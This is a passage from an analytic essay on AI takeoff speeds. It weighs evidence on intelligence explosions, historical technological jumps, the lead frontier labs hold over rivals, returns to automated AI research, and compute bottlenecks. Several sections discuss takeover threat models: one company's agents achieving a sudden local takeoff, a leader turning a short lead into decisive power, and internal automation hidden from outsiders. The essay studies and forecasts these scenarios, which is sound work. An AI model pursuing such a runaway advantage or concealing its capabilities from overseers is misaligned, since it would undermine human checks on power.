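Their most striking evidence comes from inside individual models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out long chains of thought before they answer, and the team found that these often read like a discussion among several people who question and correct one another. The conversations appeared even though training had rewarded the models only for right answers. When the researchers encouraged such exchanges, the models became more accurate. Holme (2026) admires Evans's work, but *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* treats the prediction that AI collectives will become superintelligent as one of the industry narratives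 that leading journals tend to promote.

Even if Evans and colleagues are right that intelligence is social, a sudden local takeoff remains possible, because one company can own a society of AI agents. The agents in their account copy themselves, hand out subtasks and combine the results, which could all happen in a single firm's data centres. Yudkowsky told Chollet that it makes little difference whether we count such a system as one agent or a hundred, provided it pursues its goals coherently. The debate inside DeepSeek-R1 already takes place within one model trained by one company.

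Their account does suggest a weakness in such a society. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things and make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge and much the same blind spots, so they may gain less from talking to one another than a thousand people would. A company could train its agents differently or give them different experience, but if it still needed outside ideas, it would have to trade for them, as Hanson expects.

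## Whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest

A project could pull far ahead of its rivals by making one sudden jump in ability, or by improving faster than they do for long enough. Past technologies give some idea of how common such jumps are. The second route depends on how close the rivals are when progress speeds up and how soon they get whatever is speeding it up.

### A weaker version comes first

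Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will usually make a slightly worse version of something first, because it is easier to make. Before any AI can do all the work of a research laboratory, there should be one that does most of it, or does all of it slowly and at great expense. That weaker system would already be very valuable and would have changed business and war. Whoever built the stronger system would be competing with people who had something nearly as good.

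Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from trade and copying, but Christiano's argument needs fewer assumptions. It works whether or not intelligence consists of thousands of separate parts, and Christiano thinks Hanson's claims about how intelligence is structured distract from the simpler point.

Christiano also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first single year in which output doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore require growth of 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never come close to.

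The research group AI Impacts applied the test to history. It looked for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution counts as slow. The two exceptions are weak evidence because estimates of output in prehistory are very rough.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out a flaw in the test. AI could develop gradually but have little effect on total output until late. Suppose the AI part of the economy quadruples every year, without any jump, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. The first year in which world output doubles begins when AI makes up about a third of the economy. Output has risen by only about 67 percent in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast. If the AI part only triples each year,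 the takeoff counts as slow.

Yudkowsky objected to the test in his 2021 exchange with Christiano because he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. The test also doesn't measure who owns the AI, and one company could account for nearly all the growth in a slow takeoff. Christiano's underlying argument is better evidence about a single project's chances than his test is, but it has exceptions. Half a critical mass of uranium doesn't produce half an explosion, and Hanson expects brain emulations to be of little use until they are complete.

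### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts spent several years looking for such exceptions, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 technological trends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the team started with about ninety suggestions. The sources included questions on Facebook and Quora, people hoping for a cash reward, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The team kept cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data.

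It measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. The team called a jump "large" if it exceeded a hundred years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events were both:

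| Event | Year | Change in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure: from 13 metres to 62.5 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Heaviest ship: about five times any earlier one |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Short message across the Atlantic: from over a week to a few hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | The same message: from hours to minutes |
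| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest height reached: from about 1 mile to 25 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Crossing speed: about four times that of the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span: nearly doubled |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT: from about 2 to 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Weapon from Moscow to New York: from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
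| High-temperature superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconductor: from about 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90 |

AI Impacts (2015) estimated that the second cable was 1,335 years ahead of trend, the missile about 500 and the flight 351.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found at least one large, robust jump in about a third of the trends it studied. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent a year for each trend, or 1 percent a decade. The investigation treats these figures as a loose upper bound because the team sought out trends with jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where the rate is low, though it calls this an open question.

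Four of the ten events set records for speed across the Atlantic. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, so all that progress entered the record at once in 1919. Missiles also had a threshold, since a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone who had followed rockets could have predicted the jump. Nuclear weapons had a threshold too, the critical mass, along with newly discovered physics and a budget of about $23 billion in 2018 money.

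With the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun, by contrast, somebody paid for an extreme in one respect and accepted poor results in others. The ship ran at a loss for years, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had an average of 4.6 jumps of all kinds, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This fits Christiano's argument, since AI developers compete hard on overall usefulness. However, Grace lists the effect of such effort as a question still to investigate.

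The study's two AI trends were smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of trend stands out, and AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead. But AI research may have its own threshold, the point where no step needs a person. AI's ability could rise smoothly to that point, and research could then suddenly speed up. I therefore put more weight on what caused the past jumps than on the figure of 1 percent a decade.

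The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. British warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, but about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. A self-improvement loop with a growth exponent above 1 follows the same kind of curve, so an intelligence explosion need not break with the trend. Ships did not keep growing along the curve, however, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

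### How close the developers are now

The gap between developers is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to match it.

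The gap grows by a day every day until the next open release, which accounts for part of the 93 days. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the company itself was only 52 days behind.

The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, using an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on those with private questions, but four to six months on those with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

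Measurements differ on whether the leaders are pulling away. In *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has been wider since. Raschka's data show no steady widening. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On these last two measures, followers have roughly kept up while the leading laboratories handed more of their work to AI. That is some evidence against a runaway lead so far, but it is a weak guide to what would happen after a much larger speed-up.

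The leading closed laboratories are also close to one another. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). When Epoch AI compared open and closed models in May, a gap of that size corresponded to about four months.

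These figures cover only public models. The leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released, so the public gaps understate their lead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use new systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. The true gap is the public gap plus the time the leader holds back its models, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, a public gap of three months means a true gap of six.

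### What a tenfold speed-up does to a three-month lead

Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of its rival when AI makes its research ten times as fast, and the rival continues at the old pace. In the three months the rival needs to reach the point where the leader was, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress, so its lead grows to 30 months. If software efficiency doubles every three months at the old pace, as Forethought assumes, the leader's software goes from twice as efficient as the rival's to about a thousand times as efficient.

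The result depends heavily on how much of the speed-up the rival gets. Here the lead is in months of progress at the old pace:

| Rival's speed-up | Lead after three months | Lead after a year | Leader's software advantage after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 111 months | 1,024 times |
| 5 times | 18 months | 63 months | 64 times |
| 9 times | 6 months | 15 months | 4 times |
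| 10 times | 3 months | 3 months | 2 times |

More likely, the rival gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same level of AI, three months after the leader. The lead then stops growing, but it stays at what would have been 30 months of progress at the old pace. This gives the leader a thousandfold advantage in software, even though the rival is only three months behind.

Whether a three-month lead is decisive depends on what the leader does with it. If the leader uses the time for further research and then hits a ceiling on improvement, the rival reaches the same ceiling three months later and the lead disappears. But the leader might use its advantage before then. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might act first.

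The tenfold figure is an assumption. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion. If research sped up twofold instead of tenfold, a three-month lead would equal only six months of progress at the old pace, or two doublings.

### What widens a lead and what closes it

A leading project can most reliably keep a speed-up to itself by not giving outsiders access to the model that provides it. If it sells access, rivals can use the model in their own research. They can also train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions distillation, alongside talent, as a possible way for followers to compete.

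A company that holds a model back gives up sales that could pay for more chips, so it may be unwilling to do so for years. In the example, though, it only needs to hold the model back for three months. Outsiders might not find out in time because, according to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules don't adequately cover companies' internal use of the AI they build.

Chips are harder to copy than ideas. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If λ is 0.5 in the equation derived from Jones's, a laboratory with seven times as many chips as another improves about 2.6 times as fast with the same software. A follower with fewer chips could therefore fall behind even if it stole all the leader's ideas.

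*Foom and doom 1* considers whether a small team might remove this advantage by finding a new kind of AI that needs few chips. A commenter replies that any such method would probably work first on a huge cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If so, a large laboratory would build superintelligence before the small team. A runaway lead is therefore much more plausible for one of today's few leading companies than for the obscure project in the original foom scenario.

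Closed laboratories may also benefit from user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train models directly on this feedback, which is harder to collect for developers whose models run on other people's computers.

Several things help rivals keep up with a leading project. Published research gives everyone the same starting point, and even when a method is secret, rivals who see its results learn that they are achievable. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek released a comparable model within months. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company now holds the record on Epoch AI's index. Job changes may spread less knowledge as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will understand the newest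 methods well enough to take them elsewhere.

A trailing project can catch up suddenly by stealing the leader's work. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, helped by design information from spies. Someone who stole a trained model would get the speed-up it provides, but not the chips needed to make full use of the model. Attacks are also getting cheaper for followers. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn unreleased Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The leader would have a stronger model for defence, so it isn't clear which side would gain.

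Chan and colleagues think the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, but it would have to happen much faster than it does now. DeepSeek's 130-day delay was short by the standards of most industries, but if AI progressed ten times faster, the same delay would equal more than three and a half years of progress at the current pace. Followers could use their own AI to copy the leader more quickly, but that AI would be weaker than the leader's.

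## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better

Whether AI research keeps speeding up depends on whether better AI increases research output faster than further improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

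Research gets harder whether r is above or below 1. AI improves faster than research gets harder as long as r is above 1, meaning that each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

### Moore's law and the general record

In the 1990s Yudkowsky argued, much as Solomonoff had, that once computers did chip research, each doubling of their speed would take half as long as the one before. Hanson objected in *Singularity* that over the previous half century the doubling time had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware. He doubted that hiring twice as many people would double the pace, or that a large number of researchers could have advanced computers much in 1700. Damien Sullivan (1998) added in a reply that engineers' tools had improved too. They were using programs on one chip to lay out and simulate the next, so Yudkowsky was wrong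 to describe the minds behind Moore's law as "constant, unenhanced".

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) supplied the figures Hanson had asked about. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). The economists found the same pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Their 2017 working paper explained that exponential growth continued because research effort rose enough to make up for the decline.

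Thorstad used this rise in research effort to argue against Bostrom, but it implies a high value of r. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That makes r about 5, which means chips got better much faster than chip research got harder. Eth and Davidson also cite an r of about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and about 7 for computing hardware in general, though they think both may be somewhat too high.

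Better chips did not supply more engineers, so the doublings did not speed up. In Jones's equation, a workforce that grows at a steady rate produces a steady doubling time, which is what Hanson had noticed. Sullivan's point about tools lowers the estimate of r, because engineers with better tools do more research than a head count measures. If tools had made each engineer ten times as productive by 2014, research effort would have grown 180-fold and r would be about 3.

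Chips are an unusually favourable case, and research can get harder either faster or slower than the ability to do it grows. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson wrote that economic growth tends to slow as innovators use up the easy ideas, and to speed up as a larger economy lets people explore more innovations.

### Estimates for different kinds of software

To estimate r for software, researchers need to know how fast the software improved and how fast the effort behind it grew. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presented new methods for doing this, and Epoch AI has applied them to several fields. For image recognition, it measured the computing needed to train a program to a fixed level of accuracy, which halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort.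 Eth and Davidson list these central estimates:

| Field | r | Gain in efficiency when total research doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | 11 times |

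Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. For image recognition, where Eth and Davidson think the evidence is most relevant to advanced AI, the range is 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. They advise readers to take this with "an especially large grain of salt", and they are right to, since close to half of the families barely improved, which puts r near zero for those families.

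Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it better tools, and this multiplies the gains from better training. Efficiency figures also understate the value of new abilities. Each of these might double r, so they guess that it lies between 1 and 4. But researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year, which may have produced some of the progress. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of hardware.

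They conclude that an explosion on fixed hardware is reasonably likely, though they aren't confident either way. Software could still improve quickly if r were below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency took a month and r were 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient within the first year.

### Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent

Davidson and Thomas Houlden produced a more detailed estimate later in 2025, in the Forethought paper that supplied the rule for how doubling times change. They start from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and adjust it five times:

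| Reason for the adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick up easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

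Some of these steps are based on data. The first doubling is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. The last step applies the paper's rule that r declines as software approaches its limits.

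The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Their best-known result, that progress has about a 60 percent chance of accelerating after AI takes over, depends on these adjustments. They let r vary from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, and give equal weight to equal percentage changes. About 58 percent of that distribution lies above 1, which gives the 60 percent figure. Without the first doubling, the median would be 0.6 and the chance about 27 percent. With that doubling but without the cut for the scale of hardware, the median would be 2.1 and the chance about 84 percent.

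The fast progress in their forecast comes mostly from an initial jump in speed rather than from later acceleration. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, at their median values, each doubling would take only about 3 percent less time than the one before.

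Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so making software progress eight times faster would, by itself, produce roughly four years of ordinary AI progress in one year. They put the chance of at least three years' progress in one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year at about 20 percent.

Weaker AI systems might find many of the easy improvements before this scenario begins. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually and got much the same result. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers, and the 60 percent figure is sensitive to a single adjustment, which suggests their caution is warranted.

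### Efficiency and capability

The standard equation treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

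Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress, and an intelligence explosion needs enough of both. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, while efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and those tasks limit how fast the research can go. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its supply of artificial research labour doesn't grow.

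Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less work on another. If σ is zero, no amount of extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model of automation.

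The calculation is simpler for efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.92), while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing the first continuous rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. In this model, a policy that lowered those returns by 6 percent would rule one out.

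Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. The times skilled people take on METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. By these figures, software progress shrinks the human-only share at a rate of about 1.16 a year, so the capability returns are 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5.

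Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random in 200,000 simulations. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1. Only capability improved fast enough in 37 percent, only efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is the share of cases in which an explosion occurs when the inputs vary across the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

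The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The estimate of efficiency progress combines four published rates, three close to 1 and the fourth 0.09. Leaving out the fourth would raise the estimated efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower them to about 0.1.

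The high figure for capability is also uncertain. Tadepalli used only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and none longer than 18.5 hours, to estimate how much work each doubling of the horizon covers. If the calculation includes tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above 1 but by a much smaller margin.

Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for humans. An AI with better judgement than any human about which experiments to run would count only as a more efficient worker. The model is therefore of little use for assessing an explosion driven by such judgement, which is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

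### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The two Forethought papers are about what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop is now, while humans still do much of the work. Progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

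Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the first term, r, is 1. For the last term, they measure capability with Epoch AI's general index, on which a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency corresponds to about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

To see whether each point adds 15 percent to research productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At 15 percent a point, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think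 the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would make the real return even lower.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity rose from two to four times the old level over the last five points alone, it grew about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

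Their answer is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's. Doubling software efficiency doubles the supply of research labour when AI does all the research, but adds less when AI does only part of it. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough through automation alone, even if r stayed the same.

AI progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with the parts of AI research where results are easy to check.

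### Why the estimates are weak

Researchers usually measure effort by counting published papers or employees. A count of papers about language leaves out relevant work from other fields. For example, language models use shortcuts between the layers of a network, called residual connections, that came from research on image recognition. Counting employees at AI companies also excludes the university research those companies learn from. If outside research has grown more slowly than the companies have, total effort has also grown more slowly than the estimates assume, and r is higher than estimated.

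Tadepalli's figures for efficiency returns vary widely with the measure of effort. The returns are 1.07 if effort is measured by the staff of leading laboratories. Adding computing power for experiments lowers them to 0.8, because computing power has grown faster than staff. The returns are about 4 if effort is measured by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers have grown by only about 23 percent a year.

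Language models ought to provide the most relevant evidence, and Tadepalli reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r for them at 1.9, with a range from 1.1 to 3.2. The whole range is above 1, which would make this the strongest evidence so far for an explosion, but the estimate relies on a count of papers and covers a period when computing power was growing. If experiments account for two-thirds of research input, as their share of spending suggests, and the computing power for them stops growing, extra artificial researchers affect only the remaining third. In the simplest model, that divides r by three, lowering it from 1.9 to about 0.6.

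The figures for software progress are no more reliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Some cover only the main phase of training while others cover everything, and the lowest applies only to small-scale training. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.4 at the lowest estimate and about 2.1 at the highest. Estimates for recent models are especially uncertain because outsiders know so little about the computing used to train them.

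Some apparent improvements in AI software may really be benefits of larger computers. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without certain innovations, then projected the differences to the largest scale. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the amount of computing contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help at any scale contributed the remaining factor of 2.6. The 0.09 in Tadepalli's calculation comes from this 2.6-fold gain.

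Cunningham and colleagues write that, in an extreme case, this could mean better algorithms help a loop on fixed hardware only up to a limit set by its computing power. Further discoveries would then be useless until someone built more hardware. But developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If the hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other methods. Gundlach's result therefore weakens the case for a high r but doesn't show that r must be low.

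Finally, all these estimates come from periods when research effort grew a few-fold a year at most. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, it grows 900-fold all at once. The equation puts no firm limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and the historical record doesn't show how much that would slow progress with 900 times the labour.

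### Experiments that could narrow the range

Controlled experiments could separate effects that the historical data mix together. To learn how much software progress comes from better data, researchers could train old and new algorithms on the same data, and train copies of one algorithm separately on old data and new data. A laboratory could also randomly assign its teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much each team improves the software. This would show whether AI researchers could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips.

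It would also be useful to test whether improvements that researchers find in small training runs work in large ones too. If they do, AI systems doing research could learn a great deal from small experiments. But few organisations could run this test at the largest scale, because it would take as much computing as a leading laboratory uses to train a new model.

Gundlach and colleagues have done part of this with their retraining experiments, though they had to extrapolate to the largest models. Randomly allocating computing was still only a proposal in September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues listed it as an option for laboratories and noted that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers to make it cheaper. Laboratories could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. This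 would be cheaper still, but it would measure opinions.

They cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", but they found very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data. Better data would still help artificial researchers if they could produce it themselves, but much less if it had to come from human experts, whose numbers don't grow as software improves.

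In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Laboratories could help pin down that rate without running an experiment, by regularly publishing how much computing their newest models need to reach the same score on a fixed set of tasks.

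## Compute, experiments and other limits on a research speed-up

Most estimates of r treat research as a single kind of work, but AI research also needs chips, time and human decisions. A company with a million artificial researchers could still be short of all three.

### Work that AI cannot take over

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies directly to research. If AI makes nine weeks of a ten-week project instant, but only people can do the last week's work, such as deciding which results to trust, the project goes only ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

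1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90 percent of a project's work ten times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 5.3 times as fast. Raising the share of work that AI does matters more than making the AI faster, because the maximum speed-up is tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same idea to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. When machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth comes to depend on the essential tasks that machines have not improved. Farming, for example, became so productive that it is now a tiny part of rich economies, so a further thousandfold gain there would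 add little to total output. Such tasks can limit research too. In the model, fully automated research can produce a singularity, but a few essential human tasks may be enough to prevent one.

Amdahl's limit rises if AI keeps taking over tasks. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of METR's time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Two doublings would shrink a human share of 10 percent to 4 percent and then 1.6 percent, raising the limit from 10 to 25 and then to about 62. Chan and colleagues cite indirect evidence that an explosion could happen even if some tasks still require humans, as long as AI takes them over fast enough.

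But some of the remaining work may not involve thinking. A researcher often has to wait for a computer to finish an experiment, and a cleverer researcher waits just as long unless they can find an experiment that needs less computing. Tadepalli's model leaves out this wait because it covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. Its finding that 49 percent of simulations ended in an explosion therefore depends on the assumption that no shortage of chips for experiments or training limits progress.

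### Chips for experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson counts this shortage among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between using a laboratory's chips to run AI researchers, to run those researchers' experiments and to train the next model. More efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers, but those researchers then have to share the chips for their experiments.

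How much limited compute would slow AI research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher can design better experiments, drop the unpromising ones and test ideas on small models first. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test even a good idea at scale, which takes a lot of compute.

Economists describe this trade-off with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weights, total research effort is

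F = [½ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace computing. (Tadepalli's σ was the same kind of number, but for different research tasks.) If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F can never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which grows without limit as L grows. The middle column below uses the 900-fold increase in labour from Davidson and Houlden's scenario.

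| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 30 times | none |
| 2 | 240 times | none |

The dispute is largely about the value of σ. If σ is 0.5, a million artificial researchers would at most double the pace of research, which would not amount to an intelligence explosion. If σ is 0.83, there is still a limit, but a laboratory could do decades of research in a year before reaching it.

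The limit also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.5 the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, and the weight on computing is the share of work that stays slow. If that weight is a tenth instead of a half, the maximum speed-up is tenfold, as in the ten-week project.

The limit also depends on which year the weights apply to. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the weights were equal at some past date, and that since then, to use made-up figures, computing for experiments has grown a millionfold and labour a thousandfold. Labour would now be the scarce input, and unlimited labour would speed up research about a thousandfold. If the weights are instead set equal today, the limit is twofold. Anyone who believes in the low limit therefore has to explain why the extra computing hasn't made labour scarce. One possible explanation is that experiments have to grow along with the models, so a laboratory with a million times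 the computing can't run a million times as many useful experiments.

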